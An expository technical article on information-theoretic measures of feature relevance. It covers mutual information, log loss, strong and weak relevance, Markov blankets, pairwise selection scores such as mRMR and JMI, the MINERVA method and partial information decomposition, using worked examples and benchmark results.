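# Information-theoretic measures of feature relevance and the explanation of machine-learning decisions

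## Entropy, mutual information and what a relevance score is meant to measure

A predictive model turns many input variables into a single prediction. A bank's model may use an applicant's salary, debts and payment history to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. An intensive care unit's model may use a patient's age, existing conditions and laboratory values to estimate their risk of death. Applicants, doctors and regulators want to know which inputs mattered, and how much. One family of answers comes from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In this approach, an input matters to the extent that knowing it reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

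A feature is an input variable, written X1, X2 and so on. The target, written Y, is the real-world quantity that the model should predict, such as whether the applicant repays. The model output is the model's actual prediction, which can differ from the target. An attribution is a score for a feature's share in a prediction or in a model's performance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes feature attribution as the predominant approach in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

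### The basic quantities

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits: nothing if the outcome was certain, one bit for the fall of a fair coin, 3.3 bits for an event with a one-in-ten chance. The average surprise over all outcomes is the entropy:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

If half of a lender's borrowers default, H(Y) is 1 bit. If one in ten defaults, it falls to 0.47 bit because a guess of "repays" is usually right, and if nobody defaults, it is 0. Weissman's Stanford lecture notes, *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2024), prove that a variable with M possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ M, which it reaches only when all M values are equally likely.

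Shannon derived the logarithm in the formula above from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. When a choice happens in two stages, the total uncertainty should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties at each stage. Only this formula meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit.

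Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone learns the value of a feature. It takes the entropy of Y among the cases that share a value x, and averages these entropies according to how common each value is:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

This average never exceeds H(Y), and equals it only when X and Y are independent.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

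D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average extra surprise for someone who expects q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero only if the distributions agree, and swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who puts repayment at 90% when the true rate is 50% has an average of 0.74 bits of extra surprise, compared with 0.53 bits when the forecast is 50% and the true rate is 90%.

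Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It also equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is therefore never negative, it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it has the same value in both directions. Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, connects it to accuracy through Fano's inequality, which sets a floor under the error rate of every possible classifier. With g classes,

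P(error) ≥ (H(Y) − I(X;Y) − 1) / log₂(g − 1)

If 16 diagnoses are equally likely, H(Y) is 4 bits. If the available tests carry 1 bit of information about the diagnosis, any method that uses only those tests will be wrong for at least 51% of patients.

Conditional mutual information is the further reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X, for someone who already has Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

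Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Mielniczuk notes that partial correlation, a more familiar measure, lacks this property. A chain rule connects conditional and ordinary mutual information: I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The information a pair of features carries about Y is what one carries alone plus what the other adds.

### The noise-cancelling example

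Haufe and colleagues discuss a two-feature prediction problem in which one feature, X2, helps although it is independent of the target, Y. The other feature is X1 = Y − X2, so X1 is the target with some noise subtracted, and X2 is a clean recording of that noise. For example, Y and X2 could be two fair coin flips, each with the value +1 or −1.

Real data can have this structure. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model given the patient's age can adjust the reading for what is normal at that age and predict the disease better, even though age alone does not predict it.

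The example has four equally likely cases.

| Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | 1/4 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Before an observer sees any feature, the entropy of Y is 1 bit. When the observer learns X1, half the time it is +2 or −2, and Y is then certain. The other half of the time it is 0, and Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. So H(Y|X1) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and I(X1;Y) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit.

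X2 alone gives no information about Y. Among the rows with X2 = +1, the target is +1 once and −1 once, and the same holds for X2 = −1, so H(Y|X2) is still 1 bit and I(X2;Y) = 0. But X1 + X2 equals Y in every row, so the two features together determine Y, and I(X1,X2;Y) = 1 bit. Once X1 is known, learning X2 removes the remaining half bit of uncertainty, so I(X2;Y|X1) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bit.

The chain rule gives a total of 1 bit in either order. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 if X1 comes first and 0 + 1 if X2 comes first. In the second case, X1 contributes a full bit because the noise is already known and can be subtracted.

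*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example with a sign changed. One measurement contains a signal plus a distractor, and another contains only the distractor. The distractor alone doesn't help a classifier beat chance, but a classifier with both measurements recovers the target perfectly by subtracting the second from the first.

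### Why log loss estimates conditional entropy

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real borrowers or patients, so analysts need a route from data to these quantities. The most common one runs through log loss, a standard training objective for classifiers that output probabilities. If a model gave probability q(y|x) to the outcome that occurred, its loss on that case is log₂(1/q(y|x)), the surprise of the outcome by the model's own probabilities. (Software often uses natural logarithms and reports the result in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.)

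Weissman proves that the average surprise under a distribution q is never below the entropy of the true distribution p, and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. Applied at each value of the features, this gives

average log loss = H(Y|X) + average D(p(Y|x)‖q(Y|x))

A model with exactly the right probabilities has an excess of zero, and its log loss equals the conditional entropy. A good but imperfect model has a slightly higher loss. The equation concerns the average over the whole population, so the loss has to be measured on new cases, because a model that has memorised its training data can have almost no loss on that data.

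In the noise-cancelling example, the best predictor loses 1 bit per case without any features, 0.5 bits with X1 alone, 1 bit with X2 alone, and nothing with both. The differences between these losses give every mutual information derived above. A worse model's losses would give the wrong values. For example, a model that gave 90% probability to Y = +1 whenever X1 = 0 would lose 1.74 bits on average in those cases instead of 1. The extra loss of 0.74 bits is the same as for the overconfident loan forecaster.

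Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, extend this reasoning to a class of explanation methods that withhold features from a model and observe what changes, of which they identify 26. For methods that track average log loss, they show that the negative of the loss with only a subset of features available equals the mutual information between that subset and the target, up to a constant. The result requires an optimal model and a removal rule that fills in the withheld features with values that fit the known ones. They concede that real models are rarely optimal. If a score subtracts one loss from another and the model is not optimal, both losses are too high by unknown amounts, so the difference can be too large or too small.

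Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove in *Null importance* that, for a rich enough class of models, removing a feature leaves the best achievable loss unchanged exactly when its conditional mutual information with the target, given all other features, is zero. Their proof requires a loss that only the true probabilities minimise, such as log loss. Squared error does not meet this requirement. For example, removing a feature that affects the spread of house prices but not their average would leave the best squared error unchanged, even though the feature carries information about the price.

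### Target or output, one case or all, building or explaining

Information about the target is easy to confuse with information about the model output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives an example from neuroscience. When an XAI method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, readers typically assume that the region is correlated with the disease or even causes it. But the method may have measured only the region's influence on the model.

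In Covert and colleagues' formulas, comparing a model's predictions with the true labels leads to mutual information with the target, while comparing them with the full model's predictions leads to mutual information with the model output. The two values are equal for an optimal model but can differ greatly for a flawed one. If a bank's model rejects everyone from one postcode, then postcode carries a good deal of information about the model output, regardless of how reliably the residents repay their loans. A feature can also carry information about the output of a model that never reads it. If incomes vary with postcode, the outputs of a model that uses income but not postcode will still vary with postcode.

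Mutual information is a global measure because it averages over all cases. In the intensive care example, a global method gives age one score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. A common local counterpart is pointwise mutual information, log₂(p(y|x)/p(y)), which measures how much less surprising the actual outcome is to someone who knows x. In the noise-cancelling example, X1 = +2 provides 1 bit and X1 = 0 provides none, so the global value of 0.5 bit matches neither case.

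At the local level, information also cannot safely be described as a "reduction in uncertainty". Suppose a scan raises a patient's risk of a disease from 1% to 50%. The scan is informative, but the entropy rises from 0.08 bit to 1 bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 2.3 bits. Over all patients and scan results, the drop in entropy and the divergence both average to the mutual information, so the choice between them matters only when scoring a single patient.

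A relevance score can help someone build a model or explain a finished one. A model builder wants a small set of features that keeps the predictive information. Mielniczuk gives three reasons: some features are expensive to measure, surplus ones encourage overfitting, and small models are easier to understand. Filter methods choose features from the data alone, whereas wrappers look for the features that suit a specific model. Suppose a dataset records income twice, in dollars and in euros. The builder can drop either column without losing information. But if an existing model reads both, an explanation that names only one misrepresents the model. Covert and colleagues warn that explanation methods that select a subset of features are liable to do this with any correlated group.

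### From building models to explaining them

Machine learning researchers first used information theory to build models. Manning's *The birth of information theory* lists decision trees and feature selection among the later uses of entropy that Shannon, who was working on communication, did not intend. A decision tree sorts cases through questions about individual features. In the information-theoretic version, the training algorithm picks the question at each step that most reduces the entropy of the target. Practitioners call this reduction information gain, and Mielniczuk notes that the name is also used for mutual information in general. In the 1990s researchers applied the same measure to feature selection, ranking features by their mutual information with the target before training a model.

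Scores for explaining models have a more scattered history. Covert and colleagues trace permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values and record how much worse the model performs, to 2001, and a method for dividing up single predictions to 2009. Explaining single predictions became a large field only in the second half of the 2010s. LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one around a given input, appeared in 2016. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, appeared in 2017. L2X and INVASE, both from 2018, train a selector, a model that picks which features to show for each input.

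*MCIR* (2026) divides the conditional mutual information that a feature adds to a chosen set of related features by the information that the feature and the set carry together. In the noise-cancelling example, with X1 as the related feature, X2 scores 0.5/1 = 0.5.

### How relevant is X2?

Ranking by plain mutual information gives X2 a score of zero, and both numbers are calculated correctly. X2 is useless alone but useful together with X1, so the question of how relevant it is has no obvious single answer.

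Raskutti and colleagues approach such cases by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. If it means that I(X2;Y) = 0, then X2 is irrelevant. But X2 is relevant if an irrelevant feature must add nothing to the other features, because I(X2;Y|X1) is half a bit. A third criterion depends only on the model as a function. The best model here computes X1 + X2, so changing X2 while holding X1 fixed changes the result, and X2 is again relevant. Yet the model's output equals Y in every row of the table. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the output is therefore statistically independent of X2, and a score based on X2's own information about the output would again be zero.

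Statisticians call a feature like X2 a suppressor variable, and researchers disagree about whether it should get any credit. Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one that must have a statistical association with the target, which rules X2 out. Raskutti and colleagues leave the definition open and argue that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if both target the same notion of irrelevance, since a method that assigns X2 zero and one that assigns it half a bit may each have computed its own quantity correctly.

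## How relevance to a target is defined and scored in data

Feature selection researchers encountered cases like X2 in the 1990s, when they tried to define which columns of a dataset a model could do without. In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) applied four definitions of a relevant feature to one small problem and got an unexpected result from each.

The problem has five yes/no features. A, B and C are independent fair coin flips, B′ is always the opposite of B, and C′ is always the opposite of C. The target is "yes" exactly when A and B differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A model therefore needs A and one of B and B′, while C and C′ are useless. If a relevant feature must change the target's probabilities by itself, no feature qualifies, because the target stays at fifty-fifty whichever single feature is known. If dependence on the other features also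 counts, all five qualify. Under the remaining two definitions only A is relevant, so B is classed as irrelevant, like C.

### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John concluded that there are two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if learning it changes the probabilities of the target for someone who already knows all the other features. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but learning it changes the probabilities for someone who knows only some subset of the others. Otherwise it is irrelevant. In the XOR problem, A is strongly relevant, B and B′ are weakly relevant, and C and C′ are irrelevant.

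Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, restate these definitions in terms of conditional mutual information. A feature Xi is strongly relevant exactly when

I(Xi;Y | all other features) > 0

and weakly relevant when this quantity is zero but I(Xi;Y|Z) is positive for some subset Z of the other features. The two versions agree because conditional mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target's probabilities with Xi and without it. A divergence is never negative, so the average is positive as soon as Xi makes a difference in a single case that can occur.

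Both features in the noise-cancelling example are strongly relevant, because each adds information once the other is known.

Brown and colleagues point out that if every feature in a dataset has an exact duplicate, none of them is strongly relevant. Ordinary data preparation can also remove strong relevance. Kohavi and John give the example of a colour with four possible values, which programmers usually feed to a neural network as four yes/no columns. Any three columns determine the fourth, so no column is strongly relevant, even if the colour decides the outcome.

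Strong relevance also does not guarantee that a particular model benefits from a feature. Suppose the target is "yes" when A and B are both "yes" or when C is "yes", and the model can only join conditions with "and". All three features are strongly relevant, but the best such model uses C alone. It is right in seven cases out of eight, and adding A or B makes it less accurate. Kohavi and John therefore favoured wrappers over filters.

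### Markov blankets

A model builder needs a set of features rather than a verdict on each one. The Markov blanket of Y is a minimal set of features that makes all the others uninformative:

I(features outside the blanket; Y | blanket) = 0

In *Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (1996), Koller and Sahami argued that a selection method should eliminate any feature that adds little or nothing to what the remaining features provide, which covers both useless and duplicated features. They treated feature selection as a search for a Markov blanket and gave an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate one.

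A feature's relevance depends on which other features remain. When income appears in both dollars and euros, each column is only weakly relevant, so deleting every feature that is not strongly relevant would remove income altogether. Removing one column at a time avoids this, because once the dollar column is gone, the euro column becomes strongly relevant and stays.

Mielniczuk shows that a blanket contains every strongly relevant feature but may also have to include some weakly relevant ones, and that there may be more than one blanket. In the XOR problem, {A, B} and {A, B′} are both blankets. For a binary target and continuous features, the blanket is unique and contains only strongly relevant features if the distribution meets certain positivity conditions, which rule out exact copies of features.

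These definitions sort features into classes without measuring how much each one matters. A feature that adds a thousandth of a bit and one that adds a full bit are both strongly relevant, and both belong to the Markov blanket. Conditional mutual information measures how much each feature adds to the others, but these amounts need not sum to the total information the features carry about the target. In the noise-cancelling example, the two values are 1 and 0.5 bits, which sum to 1.5, although the pair carries only 1 bit. For two identical income columns, both values are 0, however well income predicts repayment.

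### A selection rule from log loss

Brown and colleagues asked which objective a selection method based on mutual information is actually pursuing. They started from conditional likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed labels given the features. Maximising it is the same as minimising log loss. If S is the set of selected features, the average log loss over a large sample has three parts:

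average log loss = error of the model's probabilities given S + I(unselected features; Y | S) + H(Y | all features)

Once S is fixed, only a better model can reduce the first part. The middle part depends only on which features are chosen, and it reaches zero when S contains a Markov blanket. Koller and Sahami had adopted this quantity as a sensible objective without deriving it. The last part is the uncertainty that remains even when every feature in the dataset is used. In the noise-cancelling example, the half bit that the best predictor loses by using X1 alone belongs entirely to the middle part.

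Filter methods assume that a builder can reduce the middle part first and train the model afterwards. By the chain rule, adding the candidate Xk with the largest I(Xk;Y|S) reduces this part the most. Forward selection adds that feature, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no candidate adds information about Y. Each step increases the likelihood as much as any single feature can.

The criterion I(Xk;Y|S) is hard to estimate when S is large. Mielniczuk considers ten selected yes/no features and 1,000 records. A single feature would have about 500 records for each of its two values, but the ten features together have 1,024 possible combinations, or about one record per combination. The features then work like an identity number. Kohavi and John describe FOCUS, a selection algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features that determines every label in the training data. On medical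 records it would choose the patient's social security number, which does not help predict labels for new patients.

### Scores built from pairs

Researchers therefore replaced I(Xk;Y|S) with scores that need only two features at a time. The following identity shows what the replacements keep and what they drop:

I(Xk;Y|S) = I(Xk;Y) − I(Xk;S) + I(Xk;S|Y)

The first term is the candidate's information about the target, usually called its relevance. The subtracted term is the candidate's overlap with the selected features. Feature-selection researchers call this redundancy, although it includes overlap unrelated to the target. The last term is the overlap within each class, among cases with the same target value. Brown and colleagues conclude that a correlated feature can be worth adding if the correlation is stronger within classes than overall.

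To reduce the identity to pairs, they assume that the selected features are independent of one another once the candidate is known, both overall and within each class. The score then becomes, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking,

I(Xk;Y) − Σ I(Xk;Xj) + Σ I(Xk;Xj|Y)

where the sums run over the selected features Xj. Lin and Tang had already proposed this score in 2006 under the name CIFE (conditional infomax feature extraction).

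Stronger assumptions lead to older scores. If any two features are independent within each class, the last sum is zero. What remains is MIFS (mutual information feature selection), which Battiti proposed in 1994:

I(Xk;Y) − β Σ I(Xk;Xj)

The derivation gives β = 1, whereas Battiti left β for the user to set. If every pair of features is also independent overall, the penalty disappears too, and the score is I(Xk;Y), the feature's mutual information with the target. In mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), β is one divided by the number of selected features, so the penalty is an average rather than a sum, and each overlap counts for less as the set grows.

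Joint mutual information, or JMI, adds up the information that the candidate and each selected feature carry as a pair, I(Xk,Xj;Y). Brown and colleagues show that this gives the same ranking as

I(Xk;Y) − average of [I(Xk;Xj) − I(Xk;Xj|Y)]

which keeps the within-class term and averages both kinds of overlap. JMI is also the average of I(Xk;Y|Xj) over the selected features. CMIM (conditional mutual information maximisation) uses the smallest of these values instead, so it compares a candidate with its closest substitute. If the dollar column is already selected, CMIM gives the euro column a score of zero. JMI can still give it a positive score, because the average includes what income adds to unrelated features such as age.

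None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. According to Mielniczuk, JMI equals I(Xk;Y|S) if, given any one selected feature, the candidate is independent of the others, both overall and within each class. This condition is incompatible with the one behind CIFE. He also reports an argument that CIFE's assumption is plausible only if the selected features depend on the target through the candidate. But then the candidate would have at least as much information about the target as all of them together, and forward selection should have chosen it first.

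### The noise-cancelling example with X1 selected

X2 alone gives no information about Y, so forward selection picks X1 first, and the relevance term for X2 in the next step is 0. The overlap between X2 and X1 is half a bit, because X1 determines X2 when X1 is +2 or −2, but both values of X2 are equally likely when X1 is 0. Given Y, X1 always determines X2, so the overlap within classes is I(X2;X1|Y) = 1 bit.

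mRMR gives X2 a score of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a rule that requires a positive score rejects it. MIFS with β = 1 gives the same result. Adding the class-conditional term raises the score to 0 − 0.5 + 1 = +0.5, which equals I(X2;Y|X1). JMI, CIFE and CMIM all give this value because they coincide when only one feature has been selected. X1 and X2 completely violate the assumption that features are independent within classes.

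A coin flip unrelated to X1, X2 or Y would have an mRMR score of 0 − 0 = 0, so mRMR would rank it above X2. The penalty counts the overlap between X1 and X2 as duplicated information, even though that overlap is what allows X2 to cancel the noise. Brown and colleagues show that mRMR is not equivalent to I(Xk;Y|S), contrary to a claim by Peng and colleagues, who introduced mRMR in 2005.

### How the scores performed

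Brown and colleagues compared nine scores on 15 standard datasets, training a nearest-neighbour classifier on the selected features because it makes few assumptions. They also used two datasets from a 2003 feature selection contest. GISETTE is a handwriting task with 5,000 features. MADELON is an artificial dataset with 500 features, designed so that a method has to evaluate features jointly. Both contain decoy features with no predictive value. The table gives the results for the six scores above. The ranks run from 1 (best) to 9, and the error rates are averages over the two classes.

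| Score | Average accuracy rank, 15 datasets | Error, GISETTE | Error, MADELON | Decoys among features selected, MADELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information alone | 5.4 | 4.2% | 10.8% | 0% |
| MIFS (β = 1) | 6.5 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 92% |
| mRMR | 3.6 | 2.9% | 35.8% | 82% |
| CIFE | 5.9 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 0% |
| JMI | 2.6 | 3.5% | 9.5% | 0% |
| CMIM | 4.5 | 2.9% | 11.8% | 0% |

As the example of the unrelated coin flip would suggest, mRMR filled most of its selection on MADELON with decoys. Mutual information alone also lacks a class-conditional term, but it reached 10.8%, so the harm came from penalising overlap without checking whether it was useful.

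On the 15 ordinary datasets, however, mRMR ranked above CIFE, even though CIFE has the class-conditional term. CIFE and MIFS add up the overlaps instead of averaging them, so the sums soon outweigh the candidate's relevance. Suppose three selected features are exact copies of a candidate that carries half a bit. The candidate adds nothing, so its score should be 0, but CIFE subtracts half a bit for each copy, which gives a score of −1. Brown and colleagues conclude that keeping the terms in proportion usually matters more than including the class-conditional one. They recommend JMI, which does both and also selected similar features when they resampled the data. JMI was significantly more accurate than MIFS at the 99% level, but its lead over mRMR was not significant, so the evidence for choosing it over mRMR is weak.

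On the contest dataset GISETTE, with 6,000 training examples, an estimate of the full criterion I(Xk;Y|S) could not distinguish between the remaining candidates after 13 features. Its error was 8.1%, and a fifth of the features it selected were decoys. The cruder scores that average overlaps did better because they were easier to estimate.

### Pairs that greedy selection misses

Forward selection can miss relevant features even with a perfect estimate of I(Xk;Y|S). In the XOR problem, A and B together determine the target, but each feature alone has zero mutual information with it, so the procedure stops before selecting anything. Forward selection finds the noise-cancelling pair only because X1 is informative by itself, so it is selected first, and X2 is informative once X1 is known.

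Scores built from pairs can also miss a feature that is informative only in combination with two others. Suppose the target depends on whether the number of heads in three independent coin flips is odd or even. When two of the flips are already in the set, the third determines the target. But JMI and CMIM give it a score of zero, because they consider it with only one selected flip at a time, and neither pair contains any information about the target. Mielniczuk describes extensions of JMI and CIFE that condition on two selected features at once, which would detect the third flip's relevance but need more data.

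Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes those that add nothing, so it would keep A and one of B and B′. However, its first step conditions on every other feature, and estimates are worst when conditioning on that many. Checking every subset is not practical either. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, note that finding the optimal one is NP-hard. They recommend I(Xk;Y|S) as the criterion because it includes information that features carry only in combination, but their algorithm also adds features one at a time.

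### MINERVA

A neural network can evaluate all the features together instead of adding them one at a time. In *MINERVA*, Muvunza, Kraev and colleagues (2025) use this approach for targets that depend on whether two features are equal. They were motivated by fraud detection, where two transactions from the same device but different users may indicate a stolen account. They prove that if the two features are independent and uniform over the same set of values, neither feature alone has mutual information with the target, although together they determine it. If each feature has two possible values, the target is XOR with the answers reversed.

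MINERVA estimates mutual information from a lower bound:

I(X;Y) ≥ average of f(x,y) over real pairs − log of the average of exp(f(x,y)) over shuffled pairs

A real pair consists of a record's features and its own target value. Shuffling matches the features with another record's target, which breaks any dependence between them. The function f is a neural network, and training it to maximize the right-hand side tightens the bound.

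To select features, MINERVA multiplies each one by a weight before it enters the network. All weights stay at 1 in the first stage of training, while the network learns how the features and the target depend on each other. The second stage trains the weights p and the network together to minimise

−(estimated information) + c₁ ‖p‖₁/‖p‖₂ + c₂ (‖p‖₂ − a)²

Here ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio ‖p‖₁/‖p‖₂ is about 5.5 for thirty equal weights and 1.4 for two, so the middle term favors solutions with fewer features. The last term keeps the overall size of the weights near a chosen value a. After training, the method keeps the features whose weights are not close to zero. The sizes of these weights are not relevance scores, because multiplying a feature by any nonzero number leaves its information about the target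 unchanged.

Muvunza and colleagues generated 50,000 records with 30 features and a target that showed whether features 3 and 8 were equal. MINERVA selected exactly those two, as did FOCI, a method based on conditional dependence. The other five methods, including random forests and a ranking by each feature's individual mutual information with the target, kept all 30.

In a harder test, a continuous target followed one of two formulas, depending on whether two features were equal. Ten of the 40 features mattered, and every method had to select ten. MINERVA found all ten, and the best of the other methods found eight. A gradient boosting model trained on MINERVA's selection explained 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 80% for all 40 features and 70% for the best competing selection. The researchers had designed MINERVA for the kind of dependence in both datasets, and they did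 not compare it with JMI or CMIM.

Another test of MINERVA used three million records from a financial company, of which 0.1% were fraudulent. The detection score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. A model with all 214 features scored 0.750. MINERVA's selections scored 0.746 with 160 features and 0.736 with 90, while ranking features by individual mutual information kept 197 and scored 0.750. MINERVA produced a much smaller model with slightly worse detection, but no method did substantially better than using every feature.

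## Information that features share and information they carry only together

In the fraud tests, the target depended on whether two features matched, and neither feature was informative alone. Information that features carry only in combination is called synergy. Redundancy is information about the target that two or more features each carry. For example, a column of incomes in dollars and a column of the same incomes in euros carry the same information. Mutual information cannot measure how much synergy and how much redundancy a pair of features has.

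### What conditioning removes and adds

Suppose X1 and X2 are both exact copies of a fair coin flip Y. X1 alone carries 1 bit about Y but adds nothing once X2 is known, so I(X1;Y) = 1 and I(X1;Y|X2) = 0. Conditioning on X2 has removed the redundancy. Now suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or. X1 alone carries no information about Y, but X1 and X2 together determine it, so conditioning on X2 adds the synergy, from I(X1;Y) = 0 to I(X1;Y|X2) = 1.

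Two features can have both redundancy and synergy. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) describes two features, X1 and X2, that each consist of two bits. One bit is the same in both features, and the other is a separate coin flip. The target Y consists of the common bit and the exclusive-or of the two flips. X1 alone reveals only the common bit, so I(X1;Y) = 1. When X2 is already known, X1 adds nothing about the common bit, but its flip completes the exclusive-or, so I(X1;Y|X2) is also 1. The two values are equal because one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy.

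In another example, the target is one of the four squares in a two-by-two grid, where X1 gives the row and X2 the column. Each feature carries 1 bit alone and 1 bit given the other, and together they carry 2 bits. These values are the same as in the previous example, even though a row and a column have nothing in common.

### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the two effects, called partial information decomposition. It divides what two features carry about the target into four parts: information unique to X1, information unique to X2, redundancy and synergy. Three equations connect the parts to mutual information:

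I(X1;Y) = unique₁ + redundancy

I(X2;Y) = unique₂ + redundancy

I(X1,X2;Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(X1;Y|X2) = unique₁ + synergy. Conditioning on X2 therefore changes the information X1 provides about Y by synergy minus redundancy. The mutual information values determine this difference, but not synergy and redundancy separately.

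Three equations in four unknowns leave one quantity free, so a value for the redundancy determines the other three parts. If no part can be negative, the redundancy must be at least I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2) and at most the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) uses this range to compare measures of redundancy. The table gives the range in bits for several examples.

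| Example | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise-cancelling | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND of two coin flips | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Two noisy copies of Y | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0 to 0.211 |
| Row and column | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

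In the noise-cancelling example, redundancy cannot exceed I(X2;Y), which is zero. All of X1's half bit is therefore unique, X2 has no unique information, and the remaining half bit is synergy. Every non-negative decomposition gives this result. Van Santen and colleagues prove that these decompositions all agree exactly when one feature carries no information about the target or adds none beyond what the other provides.

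In the AND example, the target is "yes" only if both coins land heads. According to Griffith and Ho, researchers agree only that the example's redundancy lies between 0 and 0.311 bits.

### Two ways to choose the redundancy

Williams and Beer calculated how much information each feature provides about each value of the target, took the smaller amount, and averaged:

redundancy = Σ p(y) min over i of D(p(Xi|y)‖p(Xi))

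In the grid example, the row and the column each provide 1 bit about every square, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy. Griffith and Ho object that the formula compares only the amounts of information, although the row and column provide different information. Harder, Salge and Polani had argued similarly in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that the formula does not fully capture redundancy.

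Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues started from unique information instead. In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), they argue that unique information must be useful in some situation. They consider decisions in which the reward depends on the chosen action and on Y. X1 has unique information if, for at least one such decision, someone who sees X1 can expect a higher reward than someone who sees X2. In the grid example, a bet on the row is such a decision for X1, and a bet on the column is one for X2.

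This test shows whether unique information exists, but not how much. For the amount, Bertschinger and colleagues note that the expected rewards depend only on how each feature relates to Y separately. They therefore consider every joint distribution q that preserves the relation between X1 and Y and the relation between X2 and Y, and take the smallest conditional mutual information among them:

unique₁ = min over q of I_q(X1;Y|X2)

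In the grid example, only one distribution meets this condition, and the formula gives 1 bit of unique information for each feature and no redundancy. In the AND example, the two inputs have the same relation to Y, and one permitted distribution makes them identical. Neither input therefore has unique information, and the redundancy is 0.311 bits, which may seem odd because the inputs are independent coin flips.

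The choice of redundancy measure can determine whether the benefit of a second noisy reading counts as synergy or as unique information. Suppose two sensors measure the same yes/no quantity, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Either sensor is equally useful for every decision, so the decision-based measure gives no unique information, 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.211 bits of synergy. The smallest redundancy that the equations allow is 0.320 bits, which leaves each sensor with 0.211 bits of unique information and the pair with no synergy.

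*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) suggests that analysts first decide what they expect of independent features. If the features jointly produce the target, analysts would naturally expect independent ones to have only unique information. If the features are partial observations of the target, their information can overlap.

The choice of redundancy measure affects practical conclusions. A rule common in neuroscience and physiology sets redundancy, and therefore synergy, to the largest value allowed. Van Santen and colleagues applied it to simulated yes/no targets from a logistic model with no interaction term. They found synergy in 86% of cases, including 46% with no net synergy. However, some conclusions hold under every non-negative decomposition. If conditioning on one feature increases the other's information about the target, the pair has synergy,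 and if it decreases that information, the pair has redundancy. The more informative feature's unique information is also at least as large as the difference between the two features' information about the target.

### Scores for individual features

Wollstadt and colleagues define the relevance of a candidate feature as its unique information plus its synergy with the features already selected. This sum equals the conditional mutual information I(Xk;Y|S) by the equations above. The choice of redundancy measure therefore does not affect which features their algorithm selects. The decomposition only helps to explain the selection.

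They tested this on simulated data, usually with 1,000 samples and 100 repetitions. In one example, the target followed a hidden signal. One feature recorded the signal with some noise, another recorded a weaker version of it, and a third recorded only the noise. The algorithm selected the first feature and then the noise, which carried no information about the target alone but was synergistic with the first feature. It left out the weaker recording as redundant.

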